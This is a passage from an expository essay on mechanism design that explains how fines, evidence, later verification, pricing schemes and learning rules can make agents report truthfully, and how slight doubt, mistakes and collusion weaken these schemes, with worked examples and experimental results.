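| 100 | 100 | 0.0050 | 99.9950 |
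| 99.999 | 99.999 | 0.0033 | 99.9957 |
| 99.99 | 99.99 | 0.0033 | 99.9867 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

A traveller gains by undercutting by a tenth of a cent, but not by a whole cent. So if the airline accepts only claims in whole cents, the shared lie of 100 is an equilibrium, as is every other shared claim above 60. Even at 60.01, a traveller who switched to the truth would lose a cent to save half a cent in expected fines.

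This is why Caffera and colleagues assume a continuous range of possible values. If the range had a gap, they point out, agents who all named the state just above it might be unable to profit by undercutting each other.

The airline can keep claims in whole cents if it raises the fine. With the same inspections, any fine above 6 makes it worthwhile to lower a claim by one cent. If claims have a ceiling, such a fine also rules out equilibria in which the travellers choose their claims at random, because whoever might make the highest false claim would do better to lower it. A fine of 7 works whether the antiques cost 60 or 60,000, because it only has to outweigh the loss of one cent.

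The fine needed depends on how much a step is worth to the agents, which can be a lot. Caffera and colleagues suggest using the mechanism for utilities that share a technology and want the regulator to overestimate their costs. If each utility sells a million units, a one-cent increase in the regulated price is worth 10,000 to it. With the same inspections and steps of one cent, the fine would have to exceed 6 million.

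The travellers also don't need to have paid exactly the same price. In one example, each price may differ slightly from a common value, and the airline pays each traveller their own claim if the two claims are close and no inspection proves either false. Truth remains the only equilibrium if the price differences are small enough, but the proof requires them to be smaller than the saving from undercutting, which is less than a fifth of a cent in the example above.

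### Do people undercut for so little?

Experiments with Basu's original rules suggest that many people do not make the equilibrium claim. In one at the University of Virginia, students claimed between 80 and 200 cents, and the only equilibrium was for both to claim 80. The average claim was 120 cents when the bonus and penalty were 80 cents, and 180 when they were 5 cents. When the students played repeatedly, claims fell towards 80 if the bonus was large but rose towards 200 if it was small.

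Experts behaved similarly. In another experiment, 51 members of the Game Theory Society played the version with claims from 2 to 100. Of the 45 who chose a single number, 33 chose 95 or more and only three chose 2.

These players could gain much more by undercutting than Lucy can. Getting from 100 down to 60 in steps worth less than 0.0017 would take over 24,000 cuts. The travellers claim only once, so they do not have to make these cuts one by one, but each must expect the other not to settle for a shared lie. The players in these experiments were only choosing numbers, though, and people who dislike lying may behave differently when there is a true price to report.

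### What the fine would be without undercutting

If Lucy travelled alone, the expected fine would have to exceed her whole gain of 40. With one chance in a hundred of exposure, the fine would have to be above 4,000. Even if every inspection were conclusive, it would have to be above 400. Economists call such problems costly state verification, after Robert Townsend's 1979 work. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png's 1989 model combines conclusive inspections with sizeable fines.

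Another approach uses no inspections but relies on people's information being related. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1985 that a designer can check one person's report against another's, even if the two do not know exactly the same thing, by making each bet on what the other will report.

Suppose two oil firms test the same site, their results match 60 percent of the time, and each firm could gain $D$ from a false report. The designer pays a firm $4t$ if the reports match and charges it $6t$ if they do not. An honest firm breaks even on average, since $0.6 \times 4t = 0.4 \times 6t$. A firm that reverses its result matches only 40 percent of the time and loses $2t$ on average. This loss deters the lie only if $2t$ exceeds $D$, which means the $6t$ fine must exceed $3D$.

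In general, if the results match with probability $r$, the possible loss must exceed

$$\frac{r}{2r-1}\,D.$$

At $r = 0.51$, this is 25.5 times the stakes. Honest firms also pay whenever their results differ. The bets also leave a bad equilibrium in which both firms reverse their results, because their reports then match as often as honest ones. The travellers' mechanism has neither problem, but it requires the travellers to know almost exactly the same thing.

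### A slight preference for honesty

A designer may not need inspections if someone dislikes lying even slightly. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, give this person nothing to gain from a lie. In the case of the travellers, Lucy's report would set both refunds, and Pete's would only determine whether Lucy pays a fine. She pays $F$ if their reports differ. Let $\varepsilon$ be the small value that Pete places on telling the truth. If the antiques cost 60, the payoffs (Lucy first, Pete second) are:

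| | Pete reports 60 | Pete reports 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy reports 60 | 60, 60 + ε | 60 − F, 60 |
| Lucy reports 100 | 100 − F, 100 + ε | 100, 100 |

Pete cannot affect his own refund, so he tells the truth whatever Lucy does. Lucy expects this. She gets 60 by telling the truth and $100 - F$ by lying, so she is honest if the fine $F$ is above 40. This takes two steps of reasoning, compared with the 250 in the Borda vote.

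The preference for honesty can be tiny, but the fine must exceed Lucy's gain from the lie, as in the standard procedure. Kartik and colleagues also state a version that needs only rankings. In this version, the designer must be able to replace the outcome with one that is worse for Lucy than the truthful outcome but makes no difference to Pete. For example, the airline could refuse to pay Lucy anything when the reports differ, while still paying Pete. The airline then doesn't need to know how much she values a refund, but she could lose the whole refund.

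The weak point is Pete's indifference. He can make an honest Lucy lose her whole refund at no cost to himself, and he may do so if he resents her slightly more than he dislikes lying. Fehr and colleagues observed buyers giving up money to retaliate against the seller, which suggests that this is a serious risk.

Majority voting can still leave a bad equilibrium. Suppose three people report the state, the designer follows any report that at least two of them make, and all three pay a large fine if every report is different. If all three tell the same lie, each can switch to the truth without changing the outcome, so even a slight preference for honesty is enough to make them switch. But Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in an earlier version of *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, found a bad equilibrium in which some people choose their reports at random. Suppose state 1 is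 true and everyone is indifferent between the outcomes for states 2 and 3. One person reports state 2, and the other two choose at random between 2 and 3. Nobody switches to the truth, because the other two reports might differ and trigger the large fine.

The fines can be small if the designer also splits the decision into pieces. Kartik and colleagues credit Hitoshi Matsushima with two such mechanisms from 2008, in which the reference report is truthful because lying leaves an agent slightly worse off. With complete information, this requires at least three agents.

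### Evidence that exists only in some states

Agents who want the same outcome in every state may still hold different evidence in different states. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* gives the example of a government that consults a developer and an environmental group about a building project. It wants to approve the project if the threat to the environment is low, shrink it if the threat is medium and cancel it if the threat is high. Both organisations know the threat, but the developer always wants to build and the group never does. They can prove the following:

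| Threat | Developer can prove | Environmental group can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Nothing | Nothing |
| Medium | The threat is not low | Nothing |
| High | The threat is high | The threat is high |

If preferences never change, the government can choose different outcomes in two states only if someone's evidence differs between them. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* proves that this condition, called measurability, is also sufficient if the designer can impose fines and agents can present all their evidence at once.

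Each agent names a state and presents evidence. Suppose the threat is medium. The mechanism has to deal with three kinds of lie:

- **The group reports "low".** The developer can disprove this and collects a payment from the group for doing so. This prevents the two from agreeing on "low".
- **The group reports "high".** Nobody can disprove this, but nobody can prove it either, and both could if it were true. The group therefore pays a fine for the missing evidence. A small extra charge, which is lower for agents who present more evidence, leads the developer to prove that the threat is not low. The report "medium" then has all the evidence it should have, so the group can avoid the fine by switching to it.
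- **The developer reports "low".** Only the developer can disprove this. The same small charge makes it present the evidence anyway. The group reports "medium" to match that evidence, and the developer then pays a fine because its own report implies that it has no such evidence.

These payments are large. With two agents, the payment for a disproved report is five times the upper bound on the stakes. But with at least three agents and a lottery over pieces of the decision, the payments can be as small as the designer likes. The first round uses the same rules but decides only one piece, so the designer can scale down all its payments. The reports from that round then serve as the reference for the other pieces.

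The designer does not even need to know the agents' rankings, because the mechanism works for all preferences within a known limit on the stakes. It requires checking that the right evidence exists, but it does not need most of the information about preferences that the earlier mechanisms did.

Evidence may also be available only by chance. In an example from *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (Banerjee and Chen, 2025), three firms compete for the right to drill for oil. Each firm has a 60 percent chance of holding test results that rule out a small deposit if the deposit is large, and a 40 percent chance if it is medium. The government wants to give the rights to one firm if the deposit is large and to another if it is medium.

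When the deposit is large, the firms can all pretend that it is medium. Each withholds its results one time in three, so that it presents them 40 percent of the time. The government then sees exactly what it would see with a medium deposit, and none of the firms' evidence could disprove the claim, so no mechanism can separate the two cases. A mechanism could separate them if a large deposit had even a small chance, such as 10 percent, of producing a test result that no other deposit can. Banerjee and Chen prove that the designer can implement a rule if and only if the rule never requires telling two states apart when agents in one can imitate the other in this way without risking that evidence contradicts them. Their mechanism uses bets similar to Crémer and McLean's, but only to expose false reports, so nobody pays in equilibrium if the agents all know the state.

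### Facts that come out later

Sometimes the designer learns the truth after the decision. The airline might pay the refunds now, find the shop's records a month later, and then collect a small fine. But a single fine of 5 would not stop Lucy from lying to gain 40.

In *Implementation without Expected Utility*, Matsushima (2018) therefore combines later verification with the splitting method from the Borda vote, again for at least three agents. The verified state replaces agent 3's reference report, so nobody's ranking has to change and the designer never has to choose a wrong outcome to keep a reference report honest.

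The mechanism works even if people do not maximise expected utility, that is, even if they do not value a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. Matsushima assumes only that agents prefer more money to less and that very small changes in probabilities or payments make very little difference to them. With enough reports, any fine, however small, then outweighs the effect of any single report.

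That number may be much larger than $D/F$. If an agent treats a chance of 1 in 250 as if it were 1 in 50, a piece of a decision worth 1,000 feels like 20 instead of 4, and a fine of 4.50 is too small. The designer must therefore know how strongly agents react to small probabilities, and this can't be learned from the agents' rankings of sure outcomes.

Often only part of the truth later becomes public. Matsushima (2020), in *Partial ex-post verifiability and unique implementation of social choice functions*, handles this by having agents report in two stages. Each agent first reports their own private information, before learning what the others know. This report does not affect the outcome. After learning the whole state, the agents report it $K$ times, and these reports determine the outcome. The first-stage reports, together with the part of the state that later becomes public, serve as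 the reference for the fines.

The first announcements can be truthful even if the public part directly exposes few lies. *Implementation, Verification, and Detection* (Matsushima, 2015) gives an example in which agents are in a line and each sees a number from 1 to 3. Another number, at the start of the line, becomes public after the decision. Everyone knows that neighbouring numbers always differ.

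Suppose the first agent sees a 2. If she reports 1, the public number may also be 1, which would expose her lie, whereas a truthful report carries no such risk. Since her report does not affect the outcome, even a tiny fine gives her a reason to be honest. The second agent then risks matching the first agent's honest report by lying, and the same reasoning applies to each later agent.

The timing matters. If the first agent already knew that the public number was 3, she could safely report 1.

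In a more practical example, experts advise a government on whether an earthquake will strike an area with nuclear plants. Each expert, and later the government, learns "yes", "no" or nothing. What they learn never conflicts, and at least one of them always learns the answer. An expert who has learned "yes" will not report "no", because the government might later learn "yes". An expert who has learned nothing will not guess, because the government might learn the opposite. An expert who knows the answer will not claim ignorance, because everyone else might truthfully report that they know nothing, and someone always knows.

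This depends on some combinations being impossible. If neighbours in the line could have the same number, a match would not prove a lie. Matsushima argues that people tend to ignore very rare events, so it may be enough for a combination to be very unlikely. But if that combination occurs, an honest agent may be fined, which is another reason to keep the fines small.

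## How small is too small: doubt, mistakes and side payments

Most schemes with very small fines assume that a liar expects to be caught. A liar who is caught does slightly worse than an honest agent, so nobody lies. But if a lie might succeed, the agent weighs that small loss against a large gain.

Suppose a lie succeeds with probability $q$, in which case the liar gains $D$ compared with honesty. Otherwise the liar loses only the fine $F$. The fine deters the lie if

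$$qD < (1-q)F, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q < \frac{F}{D+F}.$$

With stakes of 1,000 and a fine of 5, the fine deters lying only if $q$, the chance that a lie succeeds, is below about 0.5 percent, so lying pays if one lie in a hundred succeeds. A fine of 1,000 would deter even liars who expected to succeed almost half the time.

If a liar who is exposed loses an amount $L$ on top of the fine, the limit rises to $(L+F)/(D+L+F)$. This extra loss makes a large difference in the contracts for the buyer and the seller. In the table, the good is worth 14 and the fine is 0.01.

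| Contract prices | Test price | Gain if the lie succeeds | Loss if exposed | Lying pays if it succeeds more often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 5 | 12 | 2 | 5.01 | 71% |
| 12 and 8 | 12 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.25% |
| 12 and 8 | 13 | 4 | 1.01 | 20% |

In the second contract, lying is worthwhile if more than one lie in 400 goes unchallenged. Raising the test price to 13 helps, but makes an angry buyer more likely to refuse. A designer who knows only rankings can tell whether exposure hurts a liar but not how much, and so cannot work out how many undetected lies a contract can withstand.

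### When a challenge no longer proves a lie

Aghion and colleagues show that the slightest doubt about the state can let a lie succeed, even though the seller gains by challenging one. In their version of the example, the fine is 9, and a challenged buyer chooses between buying the good at 6 and a 50 percent chance of getting it for free. Each party sees only a signal of the value, "high" or "low", that is almost always right. When the signals differ, the buyer's is almost certainly correct. For example, if the two values are equally likely and the signals differ in about 1 percent of deals, the good is worth 10 with a probability of 99.5 percent when the seller has seen "high" and the buyer "low".

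Suppose the buyer always reports what he has seen.

1. The seller sees "high" and hears the buyer report "low". If both knew the value for certain, this would prove that he was lying.
2. Now there is another explanation, which is that he saw "low". Since she expects him to be honest, she believes this and concludes that her own signal was wrong.
3. A buyer who values the good at 10 would turn down the offer at 6, and she would have to pay 9. She therefore doesn't challenge.
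4. The buyer foresees this. When he sees "high", he reports "low" and pays 10 for a good that is almost certainly worth 14.

So the buyer cannot always be honest in equilibrium, even though both parties are almost certain of the value. In one equilibrium, though, he lies only a few percent of the time, and the seller, when she has seen "high", challenges about 80 percent of "low" reports. If a buyer who has seen "high" lies, he then has a one-in-five chance of gaining 4 and a four-in-five chance of losing 1, so he is indifferent between lying and honesty.

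The second problem is more serious. Suppose that when the signals differ, "low" is almost certainly correct, whoever saw it. Then there is an equilibrium in which the buyer always reports "low" and the seller never challenges, whatever they have seen. If the seller unexpectedly challenged, the buyer might conclude that she had seen "low" and that the good was worth only 10, even if he had seen "high". He would then refuse to buy at 6, because buying would be worth only 4 to him and the half chance would be worth 5. The seller expects this refusal, so she doesn't challenge his report even when she knows he is lying.

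If the buyer and seller both knew the good's value for certain, the buyer's threat to refuse would be empty, because a challenge could not change his mind about that value. Slight doubt makes the threat credible. A larger fine would only make the seller more reluctant to challenge.

The half-price contract has the same weakness. If the buyer takes a challenge to mean that the good is worth 10, he will refuse to pay 12. The seller then accepts a price of 5 for a good worth 14, instead of the 7 she should get.

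Aghion and colleagues prove that if a rule fails Maskin monotonicity, any finite mechanism with stages that implements it when the agents know the state has a bad equilibrium under some arbitrarily small doubts about the state. For such a rule, the behaviour that is right in one state is also a Nash equilibrium in another state, where its outcome is wrong. Subgame perfection removes that equilibrium only because it depends on an empty threat, and doubt lets the agents hold beliefs under which they would carry out the threat.

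*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* objects that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else. A buyer who trusted his own signal more than the seller's would still buy after a challenge. The seller would therefore challenge, so always reporting "low" would no longer be an equilibrium strategy for him. The robustness of SR mechanisms also depends on agents knowing their own preferences. That assumption is reasonable if the value depends on the buyer's tastes, but less so if he is buying a used machine that the seller has run for years.

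### Simultaneous reports and slight doubt

Mechanisms with simultaneous reports have the same problem if they rely on agents avoiding weakly dominated choices. Chung and Ely (2003), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, study Nash equilibria in which nobody makes such a choice. If agents are never indifferent between outcomes, a designer can implement almost any social choice function this way when the state is common knowledge. If the result must also hold when agents have slight doubts about the state, the designer can implement only monotonic functions.

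Abreu and Matsushima's exact mechanism loses its guarantee under slight doubt for a rule like the one in the Borda vote. The finite mechanism of Chen and colleagues keeps its guarantee under slight doubt, but it works only for monotonic rules.

Abreu and Matsushima's virtual mechanism relies on strict advantages, which remain if the doubts are small enough. When the charges are tiny, the doubts must be very small. In the vote with 250 numbered reports, agent 1 may gain as little as 0.001 by telling the truth in one report. If the other two agents have seen a different state, the same report could bring a fine of 4.50. The argument for telling the truth can therefore fail if the chance that they have seen a different state is more than about one in 4,500. The designer could raise the charge of 0.001 to almost 0.50, but an agent could then owe more than 120 over the 250 reports.

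Doubts about what other agents want can also spread. *Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021) gives the example of two investigators who are rewarded if their reports on a defendant match. There is a tiny chance that the first is the defendant's friend and will say "innocent" whatever the truth. In some circumstances, the second investigator thinks this more likely than not and therefore also says "innocent". In other circumstances, the first is unbiased but expects the second to say "innocent" for this reason, and so says it too. With some patterns of beliefs, this reasoning continues until both always say "innocent", however unlikely the friendship was at first.

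Pei and Strulovici's basic remedy is to acquit whenever the reports differ and to pay the investigators more for agreeing on "guilty" than on "innocent". The spread then needs a stronger suspicion at each step, so it soon stops. A refined version can approximately implement any social choice function in at least one equilibrium, but bad equilibria may remain. The investigators also receive these rewards in equilibrium, and the rewards must be large enough to justify the cost of investigating.

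### What slight doubt did in the laboratory

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested the standard procedure with 348 students in Melbourne. The good was worth 70 or 20, the honest price was half its value, and the fine was 25. A container of 20 balls represented the good. Without noise, all the balls were red if the good was worth 70 and blue if it was worth 20. With 5 percent noise, one ball had the other colour, and with 10 percent noise, two did. The buyer and the seller each saw one ball, drawn separately. Everyone played ten rounds without noise and ten with it.

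| | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who reported 20 after seeing red | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Reports of 20 that sellers challenged after seeing red | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Reports of 20 that sellers challenged after seeing blue | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| Buyers who saw blue, reported 20 and bought after a challenge | 2.4% | 27.7% | 30.2% |

In a further treatment with only 1 percent noise, buyers lied about as often as with 5 percent.

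In the last two rows of the table, the test itself fails. A buyer who saw blue and honestly reported 20 may take a challenge to mean that the seller saw red. If he does, he should think each colour is equally likely to be right, which makes the good worth 45 on average, so he should buy at the test price of 25. Sellers who expect this have a reason to challenge honest reports.

At the rates in the table, buyers earned less on average by lying than by being honest. A buyer of a good worth 70 earned 35 by being honest, 60 if they lied and went unchallenged, and 20 if they lied and were challenged. Lying would therefore earn more than honesty only if more than 37.5 percent of lies went unchallenged, and sellers failed to challenge at most 15 percent.

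But buyers misjudged how often sellers would challenge them. In follow-up sessions without noise, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues paid 90 participants for accurate estimates. Sellers challenged 85 percent of lies and 9.1 percent of truthful reports of 70, but buyers' estimates averaged 58.7 and 30.4 percent. A truthful buyer who was challenged lost 25. At the actual challenge rates, a buyer would earn 29.5 on average by telling the truth and 26 by lying. At the rates buyers expected, telling the truth would earn only 16.8 and lying 36.5.

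Experience did not correct these beliefs for everyone. About a quarter of the buyers lied in every one of the last ten rounds, so they never found out how sellers would have treated an honest report.

When the experimenters made it impossible to challenge a report of 70, buyers lied much less often. In the second half of these sessions, they lied 7.1 percent of the time without noise and 27 percent with 10 percent noise. So fear of false challenges explains most of the lies without noise, but not the extra lies caused by doubt about the value. Retaliation probably mattered little, since a challenged liar would have had to give up 60 cents for each dollar he cost the seller.

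A very small fine would have been riskier in this game. With a test price of 40, any positive fine is enough in theory, but if sellers behaved as they did in the follow-up sessions, lying would earn about 34.5 on average and honesty 31.8.

In 73 percent of the honest reports in the follow-up sessions, the buyer's own estimates implied that a lie would have paid more. A designer may be able to use this honesty, because Kartik and Tercieux's *Implementation with Evidence* shows that small preferences for honesty can make it possible to implement rules that fail monotonicity.

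### When agents cover each other's fines

A fine can be large enough to deter each agent separately but too small to deter a group. In the vote with 250 numbered reports, agents 1 and 2 would each gain 570 by lying together, and this joint lie fails only because each wants to avoid being the first to lie. By telling the truth in the first report only, agent 1 avoids the fine of 4.50 but loses a piece of the decision worth 2.28, a net gain of 2.22.

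A side contract can remove this temptation. If whoever stops lying must pay 3 to the other, both will keep telling a lie that is worth 570 to each of them. Large fines have an advantage here, because a fine above 570 would deter the two even if they acted together.

Some mechanisms resist agreements that leave someone out. If five agents vote and two collude, the other three still form a majority in every report. The travellers' mechanism needs only one honest traveller, because the airline pays everyone the lowest claim. But if Lucy and Pete make a binding agreement to claim 100, each gains 40 and faces an expected fine of half a cent.

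The contract between the buyer and the seller works even if everyone involved can agree to lie, because a false report only moves money between the buyer and the seller. Any side payment large enough to satisfy the seller would leave the buyer no better off than telling the truth would. The two can gain from lying together if an outsider has a stake in the price. For example, if the seller owes a 10 percent tax on the price, reporting 5 instead of 7 saves the pair 0.20, which they can share.

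Colluders also need a way to enforce their agreement. A court will not enforce a bribe, but people who deal with each other regularly may keep their word, and a criminal organisation may enforce the agreement for them.

Stopping such agreements can cost almost as much as the bribes would be worth. In an example from *Turning Bribes into Lemons* (Stapenhurst and Clausen, 2026), a developer will earn £10m from a hotel unless an auditor reports evidence of environmental damage. A regulator can prevent a bribe by promising the auditor £10.1m for evidence, because the developer would then have to pay her more than the hotel is worth.

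Stapenhurst and Clausen halve the cost by making the two unsure of each other's bargaining position. The regulator privately gives each a random number between 0 and 1. If the auditor reports evidence, the regulator pays £10.1m to whoever's number is at least twice the other's. This happens half the time, so the average cost is £5.05m.

Suppose the auditor and the developer consider hiding the evidence and sharing the £10m equally. Someone with a number close to 1 rejects the £5m because they have almost an even chance of winning £10.1m, which is worth about £5.05m. Anyone willing to share must then have a lower number. This improves the chances of the people with the next-highest numbers, so they reject the deal too. This continues until nobody accepts, much as fear of bad cars can drive good ones out of a used-car market.

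An outside enforcer who learns both numbers can defeat this version by arranging a deal whenever neither would win. The regulator can prevent this by replacing "twice" with a random factor kept secret during the negotiations. If the regulator cannot fine the two, essentially no cheaper mechanism blocks all such deals. More auditors reduce the cost in proportion to their number. But unlike a fine that nobody pays, these rewards cost the regulator money even when everyone is honest.

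### Setting prices instead of fines

Some recent mechanisms work without fines. In *Price & Choose* (Echenique and Núñez, 2022), one agent sets a price for every option, and the other picks an option and pays the first agent its price. Prices can be negative, but they must add up to zero.

If the seller sets the prices and the options are "trade" and "no trade", a price of 7 for trade means she must pay the buyer 7 if he chooses not to trade. A buyer with value 14 then gets 7 either way. If she asked for more, he would choose no trade, so 7 is the most she can charge. If the good is worth 10, she can charge at most 5. The result is the half-price contract, without a challenge or a fine.

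With more options, the first agent sets the price of option $a$ at

$$p(a) = u_2(a) - \bar u_2,$$

where $u_2(a)$ is what the option is worth to the second agent and $\bar u_2$ is that agent's average over all options. The second agent is then indifferent between them. In equilibrium, this agent picks the option with the highest total value, because otherwise the first agent could make that option slightly cheaper and gain. Every equilibrium is therefore efficient, and the first agent gets everything above the second agent's average. To share this advantage, Echenique and Núñez let the agents bid for the right to set the prices.

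The designer needs to know only the options, but the agent who sets the prices must know the other agent's utilities in money. The designer also cannot choose any rule other than efficiency. In the example, this leaves the seller with the same weak incentive to improve the good as the half-price contract does.

At a price of 7, the buyer is indifferent between trading and refusing, so he may refuse by mistake or out of anger, and the seller then loses 14. Echenique and Núñez mention experimental evidence from related procedures that second movers tend to be adversarial. The seller can protect herself by charging less. If the buyer would give up ten cents to cost her a dollar, she has to lower the price to about 6.36. Echenique and Núñez also extend their result to agents who only come close to the best choice, with one agent preparing for the worst the other might do.

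Slight doubt can still distort the price. A buyer might take any price above 5 as a sign that the good is worth only 10 and refuse to trade, which would force the seller to charge 5 for a good worth 14. But the good would still be sold, which is all that efficiency requires here.

*Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (Ogaku, 2025) extends the mechanism to insurers who must divide a large loss. There are infinitely many ways to divide it, so the prices must average zero over all of them. The insurers set prices in turn, and the last one chooses the division. They may disagree about how likely a disaster is, but each must know how the others assess it, and all must commit to the procedure in advance. A guaranteed payment must also be worth the same to an insurer whatever risk the insurer carries.

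### Agents who learn from regret

The mechanism in *Correlated equilibrium implementation* does not require agents to work out an equilibrium. After each round, an agent calculates the regret for each alternative report, which is how much more the agent would have earned on average so far by making that report. In the next round, the agent chooses among the reports with positive regret and is more likely to choose those with greater regret.

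In a simulation, a seller with a cost of 2 or 8 traded with a buyer who valued the good at 12 or 20. The desired price was 6 if both the cost and the value were low, and 10 otherwise. The agents started with random reports and learned to tell the truth in about 200 rounds. They typically needed 2,500 or more rounds with the mechanism of Chen and colleagues, and about 5,000 with a version based on Abreu and Matsushima's virtual mechanism.

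This does not make small fines sufficient, because when one agent challenges another's report, the challenged agent pays more than twice the largest possible gain from a change of outcome. Agents pay fines while they are learning the equilibrium, but not afterwards. The simulation also kept the values fixed, so the method suits a long-running supply arrangement better than a single sale.

The agents do not need to know each other's preferences, but the designer must know a great deal.

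| Mechanism | What the designer must know about preferences | What the agents must know about preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Price and Choose | Nothing beyond the general form of utility | The other agent's utilities in money |
| Its extension to risk sharing | That a certain payment has the same value whatever risk an insurer carries | The other insurers' valuations and views of the risk |
| Correlated-equilibrium implementation | Each agent's possible utility functions and an upper bound on the stakes | Only their own, if they can learn over many rounds |
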